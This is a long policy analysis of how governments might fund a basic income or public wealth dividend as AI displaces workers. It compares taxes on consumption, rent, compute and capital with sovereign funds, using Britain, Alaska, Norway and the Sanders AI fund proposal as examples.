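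Rich people also spend only a small part of their income. If the owner of an AI company makes £100 million in a year and spends £5 million, a 30 per cent consumption tax collects £1.5 million from him. In theory the government taxes the rest when he or his heirs spend it, but a displaced worker needs the money this year. The paper accepts that people can evade consumption taxes by paying a gardener in cash, or avoid them by cooking at home instead of eating out. When governments run into these limits, the paper favours some tax on ordinary returns on capital, even if this reduces investment somewhat.

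### When a tax on rent makes sense

Standing wants to tax rent because he thinks it belongs partly to everyone, while Korinek and Lockwood want to tax it because doing so causes no economic waste. An owner who pays the tax out of rent still covers her costs, so she has no reason to behave differently. A landowner beside a new railway station, for example, can't reduce the supply of land in response to a land tax. Korinek and Lockwood list radio frequencies, deposits of rare metals and unique datasets as other possible targets. They expect taxes on rent to become more worthwhile as capital's share of income grows and if a few companies come to dominate AI.

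Much of this rent may be too small or too hard to identify to fund a large payment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite research estimating that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income. Even if a government could take all of it, the money would fund at most about £40 a week per person in Britain, a quarter of a payment worth a fifth of output.

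High profits are also not always rent. Suppose ten start-ups each spend £100 million developing an AI system. Nine fail, and the tenth earns £1 billion. Its £900 million profit only offsets the losses on the other nine, so investors as a group just get their money back. If they had expected the government to take most of that profit, they would not have financed any of the ten.

Economists have a solution in principle, a tax on cash flow. At a 50 per cent rate, the government would refund half of every start-up's spending, £500 million in all, and take half of the winner's £1 billion. It would collect nothing overall, as it should, because the winner's income only matches the start-ups' total spending and there is no rent to tax. If the winner had earned £3 billion, the government would have made £1 billion. But few finance ministers would want to refund failed AI companies, and Korinek and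 Lockwood say that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. Standing's levy on patents faces the same problem, because some patents earn large profits from publicly funded research and others barely cover the cost of years of failed experiments.

The large AI companies may not yet have any rent to tax. Wossnig notes that they run at a loss and do not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030. Their investors are betting on large profits later, and a rent levy would raise money only if those profits arrive.

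### Taxes on compute and tokens

American politicians have concentrated on taxing the visible parts of AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. They add that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other AI laws would need more votes to overcome a filibuster. Wossnig lists several proposals to tax tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wants a "Token Tax" to pay for a fund for workers. Dario Amodei has suggested a levy of about 3 per cent on companies' revenue from AI models.

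Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on AI that people consume from taxes on AI that companies use to produce other things. A tax on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run AI, discourages investment, so they would keep it in reserve while people remain the main consumers. A token tax works like VAT if it falls only on households. If businesses also had to pay it, an accountancy firm that uses AI would pass the cost on to a bakery, and the bakery would pass it on to people buying bread. Other economists would tax automation to slow it down, which is a different aim from raising revenue.

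Tokens are a poor basis for a tax in any case. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they can reduce the number without changing the service. Wossnig also cites an estimate that the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A fixed charge of $1 on tokens that cost $10 is a 10 per cent tax, but at that rate the same tokens would cost 5 cents a year later, and the charge would be twenty times their price. A levy on revenue, like the one Amodei suggests, avoids both problems.

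### Full automation

Korinek and Lockwood would still rely on consumption taxes under full automation, when hardly any wages are left to tax, as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. Their advice changes if AI systems use most of the output, for example to build more data centres, and a few owners already have everything they want to buy. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly, including its ordinary returns.

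The paper compares that capital to a fast-growing forest, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later. In its simplest version, the best annual tax rate depends only on how much people prefer income now to income later, and comes to about 4 per cent. Suppose the AI capital is worth £100 billion and grows by a fifth each year before tax. A 4 per cent tax raises £4.8 billion in the first year, and revenue then grows by about 15 per cent a year. A 10 per cent tax raises £12 billion in the first year, but revenue then grows by only 8 per cent a year, so after about fifteen years the lower rate brings in more each year.

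Fifteen years is a long wait for someone who has just lost her job. The calculation treats humanity as a single person with a very long life, and leaves out the 55-year-old clerk who needs to pay her rent next month. The 4 per cent figure also depends on how willing people are to accept low consumption now in return for high consumption later. When the paper assumes they are less willing, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent.

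Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts parts of the argument in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a published comment on an earlier version of the paper. He thinks governments would find it easier to tax capital than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because most already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. He argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this could matter far more than the investment they discourage when a few people own most of the AI. He also wonders why an AI that humans no longer controlled would let them tax it.

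His larger disagreement is about how to spend the money. He suspects that a large, permanent basic income would do little to help societies adjust to widespread displacement. He would rather subsidise work, including activities that give people meaning but currently pay nothing. He admits this is a hunch, and the subsidies would need revenue from the same taxes as a basic income.

### A payment tied to capital

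Growiec and colleagues also expect taxes on wages to fail, but they put more weight on taxing capital than on taxing consumption. In the first of their three stages of AI, AI is a tool, and companies still need people to direct the work however much AI they have. People therefore remain scarce, and labour keeps a substantial share of income. In the second, AI can do some essential tasks alone, and workers move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Labour's share stabilises again after a period in which AI owners gain a lot. Workers who can't make that move, such as a translator who can't become an electrician, may not benefit.

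In the third stage AI can do every essential task, so production no longer needs people. Software is plentiful because companies can copy it cheaply. Physical things such as chips and robots are scarce, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. A wage tax then has no wages to tax, and a token tax raises almost nothing because it falls on software, which is cheap.

That is why the paper concludes that under full automation, a basic income can lower inequality for the long term only if it is funded from capital and grows with capital income. Its authors find that a consumption tax would also reduce inequality, but by less, because it falls on everyone's spending, including that of people living on the basic income. They think giving people shares in capital would work at least as well as taxing it. They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for governments to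 auction permits to build chips and robots and share out the proceeds. In the paper's framework, this is equivalent to a capital tax that pays for a basic income, but owners would find it harder to avoid because they pay before they build.

They also say that a basic income affects inequality only through how the government funds it. Whether this is true depends on how they measure inequality. If one person has £100 a week and another has £1,000, paying each £100 leaves the gap at £900. But the richer person now has five and a half times as much as the poorer one, instead of ten times, and the poorer person can buy twice as much food.

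Growiec and colleagues write an indexed payment as *T* = *u* × *Inc*. *T* is the total paid out, *Inc* is everyone's combined income after tax, including the payment, and *u* is the fraction of that income the government promises to pay. If people have £80 billion after tax from wages, capital and AI, and *u* is 0.2, total income is £80 billion ÷ (1 − 0.2), or £100 billion, and the payment is £20 billion.

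But the formula only determines how the payment grows, and somebody still has to fund the payment. Without a tax to cover the £20 billion, dividing by 0.8 has the same effect on total income as cutting the tax rates on wages, capital and AI.

They also consider tying the payment to the country's stock of capital, *K*, so that *T* = *u* × *K*. A country of 50 million people might have £5 trillion of capital that earns 8 per cent, or £400 billion, a year. A 25 per cent tax on those earnings raises £100 billion, which is 2 per cent of the capital, so the government can set *u* at 0.02. Each person gets £2,000 a year, or about £38 a week. If the capital doubles and still earns 8 per cent, the payment rises to about £77 a week without any change in the tax rate. If the government had tied the payment to prices instead, it would still be worth £38 a week in today's money while the owners of capital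 became twice as rich.

A payment that follows profits protects people against a falling labour share, but not against a recession. Profits usually fall in a recession, so the payment would shrink when more people needed it. Standing instead wanted an independent body to raise the payment in recessions. A government could protect people against both by saving some of the revenue from good years.

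The case for capital taxes is weaker on the question of how investors would react. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners could move their capital abroad unless governments cooperate, but they deliberately leave out people's choices about saving, which are the main reason Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes. A government acting alone could start with taxes on consumption, land and identifiable rent, and rely more on capital taxes as the labour share fell.

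### When the owners live abroad

Wossnig models how much tax a country can collect if foreign companies own the AI. He simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, with Britain as the example. He assumes that AI companies charge licence fees equal to a quarter of the value that office workers and AI produce, or about 13 per cent of the country's output. British companies can deduct these fees from their profits, so corporation tax misses almost all of the money.

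| Tax in Wossnig's model | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None of these taxes | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on the value of AI services sold in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI services levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

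A robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are in the country, but in the model competition keeps their profits low. The levy on AI services applies to licence fees and raises the same amount whether the servers are in Britain or abroad. Even the highest revenue figure, 5.2 per cent of output, would cover only about a quarter of a payment worth a fifth of output. At today's output it would fund about £43 a week, less than Standing's 2019 starting payment of £48 would be worth now.

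The ownership column shows a slower problem. Foreign AI owners use their fees to buy British companies, so each year more of the capital income that could fund a basic income belongs to people abroad. This is close to the 57 per cent case in the earlier table. Foreign ownership also makes inequality figures misleading. If the richest person in the economy lives in San Francisco, inequality among people in Britain can fall while the country gets poorer. Growiec and colleagues find the same effect in their framework.

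Wossnig assumes the size of the fees and does not present these numbers as forecasts. AI companies are not yet making such profits. If AI did more of the work and its owners could charge more, the fees could approach half of output. If free, open models forced prices down instead, foreigners would own less of the country, but the government would have little left to tax.

Companies could also book the fees through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. When Wossnig allows for this, revenue from the combined taxes on the fees falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. The United States treats taxes on digital services as discrimination against its companies. Canada repealed its tax under pressure, and Britain may give up its levy of only 2 per cent on some digital revenue.

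### Countries that sell the work AI replaces

Britain can tax what AI companies sell to customers there, but many poorer countries have the displaced workers rather than the customers. In the earlier example, a British bank replaces a call centre in Nairobi with an American AI system. If the call centre costs £10 million a year and the AI system £4 million, a 10 per cent levy on AI services would raise £400,000 for Britain and nothing for Kenya. Kenya would also lose the tax that the staff paid and the foreign currency that the call centre earned.

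India shows how serious this could be and how uncertain it is. Its largest IT companies added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), though slow demand could explain some of that. The same paper puts the cost of a human call-centre agent in India or the Philippines at $8.50 to $23 an hour, and treats voice support for foreign clients as the clearest case of AI undercutting Indian workers. But it cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, as AI companies stop subsidising their prices. That would be more than many human agents cost, so some of the work might return to them.

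The evidence on programmers is weaker. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compared hiring at 4,509 firms with staff in India before and after a contract review, which it uses to date each firm's move to AI coding tools. A year later, technical hiring was about 6 per cent lower in India and 3 per cent lower in the firms' home countries. The Indian estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a third.

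If India did lose much of this work, it would have little to replace it with. A basic income of a fifth of its output per head would be only about $11 a week, and paying that to everyone would cost slightly more than all the taxes its governments now collect. India once taxed foreign digital companies through its equalisation levy, which was much like the tax Wossnig recommends for countries that import AI. He lists the levy among the taxes that governments dropped as the United States threatened to retaliate.

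## How soon could a commons fund pay a useful dividend?

A commons fund that saved its income and paid out only the returns would need decades to pay a useful dividend. If Britain put 2 per cent of its output into such a fund every year, the fund could pay each person about £1 a week after two years and £13 a week after twenty, at today's output. A government could pay more at the start by handing out the money as it came in, which is mostly what Standing proposes, or by starting the fund with shares in AI companies.

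### What Standing's fund would collect and pay

Standing made the case for the fund in *Plunder of the Commons* (2019). The commons are the land, water, ideas and other shared things that he thinks private owners have taken over. He proposed a Charter of the Commons to win them back. Citizen's Basic Income Trust describes the charter as an attempt to modernise the aims of England's 1217 Charter of the Forest. Standing writes in *Sharing Public Wealth* that the charter should end with a permanent national fund that pays everybody a common dividend.

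Standing's (2023) chapter *Building a Commons Capital Fund* lists 27 levies that might raise £148.7 billion a year in Britain, a total he calls a guesstimate. That is about 5 per cent of output, or £41 a week for each person. Two-thirds of it would come from a 1 per cent levy on all private wealth. The levies closest to AI, on digital data, intellectual property and apps, would raise a combined £8 billion, so AI companies would pay for very little of the dividend unless their British income grew enormously.

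How much the fund may pay out depends on the resource behind each levy. For resources that run out, such as oil or minerals, Standing follows the Hartwick Rule, which the economist John Hartwick formalised in 1977. Under this rule, a country that uses up a resource must invest the rent from it and spend only the returns. Suppose an island of 1,000 people has oil worth £100 million after pumping costs. If the islanders share out the money, each gets £100,000 and their grandchildren get nothing. Investing it at 4 per cent a year after inflation would instead let the island pay each resident £4,000 a year for ever.

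Land, by contrast, earns rent every year, so the fund can spend this year's levy without leaving less for future generations. Standing treats ideas the same way, and would let the fund pay out all of a levy on intellectual property each year. Forests and fish stocks recover if somebody pays for replanting or protection, so the fund would deduct that cost before paying dividends.

I think Standing is wrong to treat rent from AI like rent from land. Knowledge lasts, but the extra profit an AI company earns from it may not, because patents expire and rivals catch up. A country with ten years of exceptional AI profits would have as much reason to save them as Norway had to save its oil money. Standing applies the Hartwick Rule to a small levy on windfall gains, so he could extend it to AI without changing his principles.

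By Standing's estimates, the rule fully covers levies that raise only about £7 billion a year and partly covers levies that raise another £13.5 billion. The fund could pay out the other £128 billion as it arrived, or about £36 a week for each person. Standing also wants to convert the tax-free allowance into a payment, so that the fund has something to distribute by the end of its first year. All of this assumes that the government could collect the levies in full straight away, but a tax on everyone's wealth would first require valuing millions of houses, pensions and private businesses.

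Standing's plan would get money to people quickly but save very little. Investing £7 billion a year, about 0.25% of output, would add less than £2 a week to the dividend after twenty years. Standing still expects that if the fund did as well as Norway's, the dividend would grow until people could live on it. But Norway's fund grew large because the country invested its oil revenue instead of paying most of it out. Standing suggests stopping increases once the dividend reaches perhaps €500 a week and spending any surplus on public services, but on his own figures, reaching that level would take a very long time.

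Standing (2018) is stricter about control of the fund. He wants democratic governance but also independence from the government of the day, so that politicians cannot raise the dividend before an election. Everyone would have an equal stake, whether or not they had paid tax, although the 2023 chapter limits payments to people who have lived legally in the country for at least two years. An elected parliament would set ethical limits on what the fund could buy. The fund would buy only foreign shares and bonds, as Norway's does, because bringing a lot of investment income into domestic markets can push up the currency and make exports too expensive.

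### The arithmetic of saving

Suppose a government saves everything it collects for the fund. Let *c* be the yearly contribution as a share of output, *r* the return on the fund's investments after inflation, and *g* the growth rate of output. The money already in the fund grows at *r* while the economy grows at *g*, so each year its size relative to output is multiplied by *x* = (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*). Adding up all the contributions, the fund after *n* years is worth this share of a year's output:

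*c*(*x*ⁿ − 1)/(*x* − 1)

If *c* is 2 per cent, *r* is 5 per cent and *g* is 2 per cent, then *x* is about 1.029. When the second contribution arrives, the first has grown to about 2.06 per cent of output, so the fund holds about 4.06 per cent.

The fund can't pay out its entire 5 per cent return, because it has to grow by 2 per cent a year to keep up with the economy. That leaves about 3 per cent of its value to pay out each year, the return minus the growth rate (*r* − *g*). After two years, the annual payout is about 0.12 per cent of output.

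If the labour share is 60 per cent, losing a tenth of average-paid work costs workers wages worth 6 per cent of output. The table compares the payout with that loss on the gradual and abrupt paths, in the ordinary case above and in an optimistic one where AI raises returns to 15 per cent and growth to 5 per cent. Every figure is a share of annual output.

| Years of saving | Payout, ordinary case | Payout, optimistic case | Wages lost, gradual path | Wages lost, abrupt path |
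|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.42% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 3% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 11% | 6% | 6% |

On the abrupt path, a fund that started when the job losses did would replace about a fiftieth of the lost wages after two years. Even in the optimistic case it would replace only about a fourteenth, because it would have had little time to grow. On the gradual path, the ordinary fund would replace about a quarter of the lost wages after twenty years, and it would need about 47 years of saving to pay out 6 per cent of output.

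Even then, sharing 6 per cent of output equally would give everyone in Britain about £50 a week, including the nine in ten workers who still had jobs. A median employee who lost her job would still be about £600 a week short.

Saving also means people go without in the early years. A government that paid out the 2 per cent as it came in would give people more than the ordinary fund could until about the twenty-fourth year. A government that saved for twenty years and then started paying out its new contributions as well could distribute 3.6 per cent of output. Saving is therefore a reasonable plan for a country that expects slow displacement and starts before most of it has happened.

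The optimistic fund matches the gradual path by its tenth year, but I wouldn't rely on this. Standing reports that Norway's fund earned an average of 5.7 per cent a year between 1998 and early 2023, before costs and inflation, so even the 5 per cent in the ordinary case may be generous. If returns fell back to 5 per cent and growth to 2 per cent after twenty good years, the payout would drop from 11 to about 3.3 per cent of output.

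Still, a fund is most likely to earn high returns if AI makes capital much more valuable, which is also when workers are most likely to need the money. This makes a fund good insurance against a falling labour share, provided it owns the companies that gain.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's dividend is the closest existing one to what Standing wants, and after nearly fifty years of saving oil money it is still too small to live on. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and the state paid the first dividend in 1982. By 2025 the fund held about $80 billion for some 740,000 residents. The yearly payment has ranged from about $330 in 1984 to nearly $3,300 in 2022, and in 2025 it was $1,000, or $19 a week.

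The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spend the money locally, so shops need more staff. The study is better evidence about a permanent payment to a whole population than any three-year trial, though Alaska's payment is small.

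Alaska's politicians have found the dividend easy to cut. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and residents got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature decides the size of the dividend each year. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 per cent of the fund's value a year to help pay for public services, so the dividend competes with schools and police for the same money.

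Norway has saved far more and pays no personal dividend. It set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, and the fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The returns go to the government, which spends them on behalf of everyone. Paying out 3 per cent of that $390,000 each year would give each citizen about $225 a week, more than Standing's top payment for Britain.

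Britain also had North Sea oil but didn't build a fund. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, uses that history as a warning about AI in *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026). He calls for a bargain in which Britain builds the machines and spreads ownership of the wealth they create.

Norway is hard to imitate, though, because it had a huge amount of oil and only a few million people. To pay every person in Britain £130 a week from returns of 3 per cent, a fund would need about £225,000 per person, or more than £15 trillion, which is over five times Britain's yearly output. If Britain saved 2 per cent of its output each year and the payment rose in line with output, building the fund would take about 75 years.

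### Taking shares in AI companies

A government that cannot wait decades could take shares that already exist. Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would create a 50 per cent public stake in the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, puts the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations. That is more than a fifth of annual American output, a share that a country saving 2 per cent of its output a year would need about ten years to accumulate. Paying out 5 per cent of the fund a year would give everyone in America a little over $1,000, or about $20 a week.

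But the fund could pay people cash only if the companies paid dividends or if it sold some of its stock. The large AI companies still run at a loss, and Fortune (2026) asks how the government would earn any income from such holdings. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year, and about half would be gone after 14 years. The payments could continue as long as the remaining shares rose fast enough in price, but by then the public's stake would have fallen from a half to a quarter.

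Sanders wants the shares partly for their votes, which a seven-member commission would use to block decisions that harm the public. The President would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Standing wants a fund kept separate from the government of the day, but a president who picked all seven commissioners would have considerable influence over both the companies and the payments. Sanders's bill comes closer to Standing's demand for equality, since everyone in America would get the same amount.

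Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would not have paid for the shares, but if share prices halved, a 5 per cent payout would fall from $1,000 to $500, and the people who relied on it would bear the loss.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits. A government that pays voters a dividend from OpenAI's shares has a reason not to fine OpenAI or help its competitors. Zuckerman suspects that the companies may want a fund for this protection. Norway avoids the problem at home by investing abroad, but Americans could not do the same, because the biggest AI companies are mostly American.

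The companies' own offers are much smaller. OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about giving the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth about $42 billion at the $850 billion valuation reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed at the time. Sam Altman wants other AI companies to match the offer. The news site The Fulcrum estimates that 5 per cent stakes from the large AI-related companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would total about $800 billion.

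The table shows what each stake would be worth per resident, and what it could pay per resident if the fund gave out 3 per cent of its value a year. The payouts for Norway and Alaska are also hypothetical.

| Fund | Assets per person | Yearly payment at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | $390,000 | $11,700 |
| Alaska's fund | $108,000 | $3,200 |
| Half of the largest American AI companies | $20,500 | $610 |
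| 5% of the large AI-related companies | $2,300 | $70 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $124 | $4 |

Altman has also made a more ambitious proposal, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If the fund sold nothing, it would own about 5 per cent of each company after two years, as much as a one-off gift would provide, and about 40 per cent after twenty. This would suit Standing's idea of a permanent claim better than a gift would, and investors could plan for it, but building the fund this way would take nearly as long as saving.

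OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a Public Wealth Fund is less specific about where the money would come from. Policymakers and companies would have to work that out together, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". The proposal's best feature is that the fund would own companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. If a bank replaces its call centre with a cheap AI system, and competition keeps the AI company's profits low, the gain goes to the bank's shareholders. A fund that owned only AI companies would have little to pay the displaced staff, while one that also owned banks and insurers would share in the savings.

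A government without spare money could borrow to buy shares. If it borrowed half a year's output at 2 per cent after inflation and earned 5 per cent on the shares, it could pay out the difference, 1.5 per cent of output a year. That is nearly as much as the ordinary fund pays after twenty years of saving. But if share prices fell by 40 per cent, the fund would lose a fifth of a year's output and the government would still owe the whole debt. Zuckerman reports that economists from left and right have warned that an American fund would add to the debt, because the government already runs a deficit.

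### A fund for a country that imports AI

The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, objects that Britain can't copy Sanders's proposal because it has no right to tax the stock of companies in California. The Institute thinks it is more urgent to stop British workers' knowledge and skills from being transferred overseas through the contracts that firms sign when they adopt AI.

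*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private wealth. Byrne's strongest example is electricity. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid, though some are probably speculative, and companies like Microsoft are getting connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give the fund some of its shares to open a data centre several years earlier.

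Byrne would build on the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI start-ups and has £500 million, or about £7 for each resident. If 300 data centres worth £1 billion each went ahead and each gave the public a 5 per cent stake, the fund would gain £15 billion. A 3 per cent payout would then come to about £6.50 a year for each person. Polling by King's College London found that 65 per cent of the public expect the benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Byrne therefore also wants to persuade people to accept AI, but a dividend of £6.50 a year is unlikely to change many minds.

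Byrne's fund would be permanent, as Standing wants. A law would still have to guarantee equal payments and keep ministers from directing the money to companies they favoured. The risk of favouritism is greater in a fund that backs British start-ups than in one like Norway's, which invests in thousands of foreign companies.

Norway's rule has a further advantage for a country that imports AI. If British firms pay large licence fees to American AI companies, a British fund that owns shares in those companies gets part of the money back. The fund would have to buy the shares at the market price, so it would get no windfall, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission. Britain could start buying now, and the income from the shares would depend mainly on how much it was willing to save.

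### Owning capital or compute

Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets, whereas a basic income gives cash. Its supporters argue that people whose wages fall need to own some of what replaces their labour. Gardels points out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of all shares, and suggests universal investment accounts so that everyone benefits from compounding returns.

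If people can sell what is in their personal accounts, those who lose their jobs will have to sell first, a problem that a commons fund avoids. A displaced courier with £5,000 in shares could pay himself £130 a week for about 38 weeks. After that he would own nothing, while a neighbour who kept her job would still have her stake. If the law forbids people to sell, the account is little different from a share in a commons fund. Standing's principles favour a ban on selling, because he thinks the commons belong to future generations too and nobody living may sell them off.

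A small fund could pay a useful dividend sooner if it paid fewer people. *Our Common Wealth*, from the think tank IPPR, proposes a British citizens' wealth fund that would pay a "universal dividend" only to young people. With 2 per cent of output saved each year, the ordinary fund could pay out about £3.6 billion a year after two years. That is £52 for each resident, or about £4,000 each for the roughly 900,000 people who turn 25 that year. This would help the graduates whom employers have stopped hiring, and over many decades everyone would get a turn. It would do nothing for a 55-year-old clerk who loses her job this year, and Standing would object that she has as much right to the inheritance as anyone.

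*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining an equal dividend with targeted help. Companies that receive major public research grants, computing power or contracts would give 1 to 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund. A tax on automation would add cash, with a lower rate for firms that retrain staff or create new kinds of jobs. The fund's returns would go partly to a dividend for every citizen and partly to insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. The insurance could give a displaced translator far more than an equal share would, but someone would again have to decide whether AI caused her loss. The tax would also require firms to measure how much of each task a machine had done. The design has not yet been tried.

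Altman has lost some of his earlier enthusiasm for cash. Knight reports that in May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He suggested public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of the computing power that runs AI, to use or sell to a company. Universal basic compute could start as soon as AI companies set aside some capacity, without decades of saving.

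The share's value would depend on how the government defined it. A fixed monthly allowance of tokens would soon be nearly worthless as income if prices kept falling as fast as they have. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better, because the quantity would rise as companies built more data centres. Either way, the courier needs pounds to pay his rent, so he would have to sell his share each month at whatever price companies were offering. His income could be as unpredictable as the wages it replaced, and it would depend on a few AI companies continuing to supply the capacity. A commons fund that owned shares in those companies and thousands of others could pay him the same amount every month.

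## What could be paid if work disappeared within two years?

A rich country that lost a tenth of its paid work within two years could probably replace most of the lost wages for a few years by borrowing. It could also send everyone a modest payment within weeks if it had prepared. But it could not afford to pay everyone a fifth of output per head unless it taxed much of the money back from people who still had jobs.

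Losing work within two years would be the hardest test of Standing's plan, which he calls evolutionary. He would start with a low payment and raise it as levies came in and the fund grew, but a fund that began saving when the job losses began would replace only about a fiftieth of the lost wages after two years. Wossnig points out that Britain's income-tax base would also shrink just as displaced workers needed a benefit. If taxes take a third of what employers spend on staff, and lost wages are worth 6 per cent of output, the government would lose revenue worth 2 per cent of output before it paid any benefits.

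Few economists have planned for job losses this fast. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine four scenarios for the American budget, and in the worst the number of workers falls by 6 per cent over three decades. A recession could speed up the losses. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession, when profits and tax receipts are also low.

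### Replacing wages or paying everyone

The wages lost on the abrupt path are worth 6 per cent of output. Replacing 60 per cent of them would cost 3.6 per cent of output, or about £110 billion a year in Britain. Paying everyone a fifth of output per head would cost 20 per cent of output, or about £600 billion a year, more than five times as much.

Replacing wages costs less than the universal payment and also gives a displaced worker more. A median full-time employee earning £810 a week would get £486 if the government replaced 60 per cent of her wage, but about £165 from the universal payment.

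Standing replies that a targeted scheme has to find the right people first. In *Recovery Dividends*, his proposal for an emergency basic income in the Palestinian territories, Standing (2024) argues that means-tested benefits often miss more than 40 per cent of the people entitled to them, even in countries with efficient administrations. If a British scheme missed 40 per cent, about 1.4 million of the 3.4 million displaced workers would get nothing. Others would wait while benefit offices handled far more claims than usual, and some would be too ashamed to apply. The poverty trap would also remain, as Standing (2020) warned in an article for the World Economic Forum early in the pandemic.

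These objections apply mainly to means tests, and a government can replace wages without one. American unemployment insurance pays about half of a person's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Claimants don't have to prove that they are poor or that AI took their jobs, which Dynan and colleagues count as a strength. But the scheme leaves out many gig workers, and 26 weeks may be too short for someone whose occupation has collapsed. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune that it also depends on a record of previous employment (Rogelberg 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). The graduates whom employers have stopped hiring often have no such record.

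The cost advantage of targeting shrinks as more people lose their jobs. *Universal basic income isn't always AGI-proof* makes this argument about a guaranteed minimum income, which tops up only those whose income falls below a set level. On the figures above, replacing 60 per cent of lost wages would cost as much as the universal payment once about 56 per cent of all work had disappeared, which is far more than the abrupt path reaches.

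### Taxing the payment back

Much of a universal payment would go to people who had lost nothing. The table shows roughly how Britain's 69 million people would be grouped if a tenth of its 34 million workers lost their jobs.

| Recipients | Millions of people | Cost of the payment, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People still in work | 31 | 9% |
| Displaced workers | 3.4 | 1% |
| Children | 14 | 4% |
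| Pensioners | 12 | 3.5% |
| Other adults | 9 | 2.5% |

The government could recover the 9 per cent by adding about 17 pence in the pound to the tax on the remaining wages. Workers earning less than about £1,000 a week would gain overall, and better-paid workers would lose. If the government also counted the payment as part of the state pension, the cost would fall to about 7.5 per cent of output. That is still twice the cost of replacing wages, and more than half of it would go to children. Standing would welcome this, since many of those children are poor whether or not AI has displaced their parents. But the displaced tax adviser would still have only £165 a week.

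Taxing the money back fits Standing's rule that a basic income be non-withdrawable. A displaced worker who found a job would keep the £165 and pay 17 pence more tax on each pound she earned, much less than the loss of 80 pence.

The main advantage is speed. The government could pay everybody in the first month and use the year's tax records to find out who had kept a job, though it would have to borrow the money in the meantime. Standing's Palestinian proposal would only encourage better-off people to refuse the payment or donate it, and a government that needed to recover 9 per cent of output could not rely on that.

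### What governments have managed quickly

The pandemic showed how fast rich countries can pay people when they already hold the right records. *What Was Seen as Utopia Will Suddenly Become Essential*, House of Beautiful Business' interview with Standing on 17 March 2020, noted that the White House and Congress were drafting a $1.2 trillion rescue package. The President signed a larger version on 27 March, and the first payments, mostly bank transfers, arrived in mid-April. Adults got $1,200 and children $500, with less for people on high incomes. Some people waited months because the tax authority didn't have their bank details, and many who were too poor to file a tax return had to register first.

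The later rounds were faster. Congress approved $1,400 a person in March 2021, and most of the money arrived within about a week. The payments show that a government can send money quickly, but they were too small to show that it can send enough to live on. The three rounds together gave an adult $3,200, or about $62 a week over a year.

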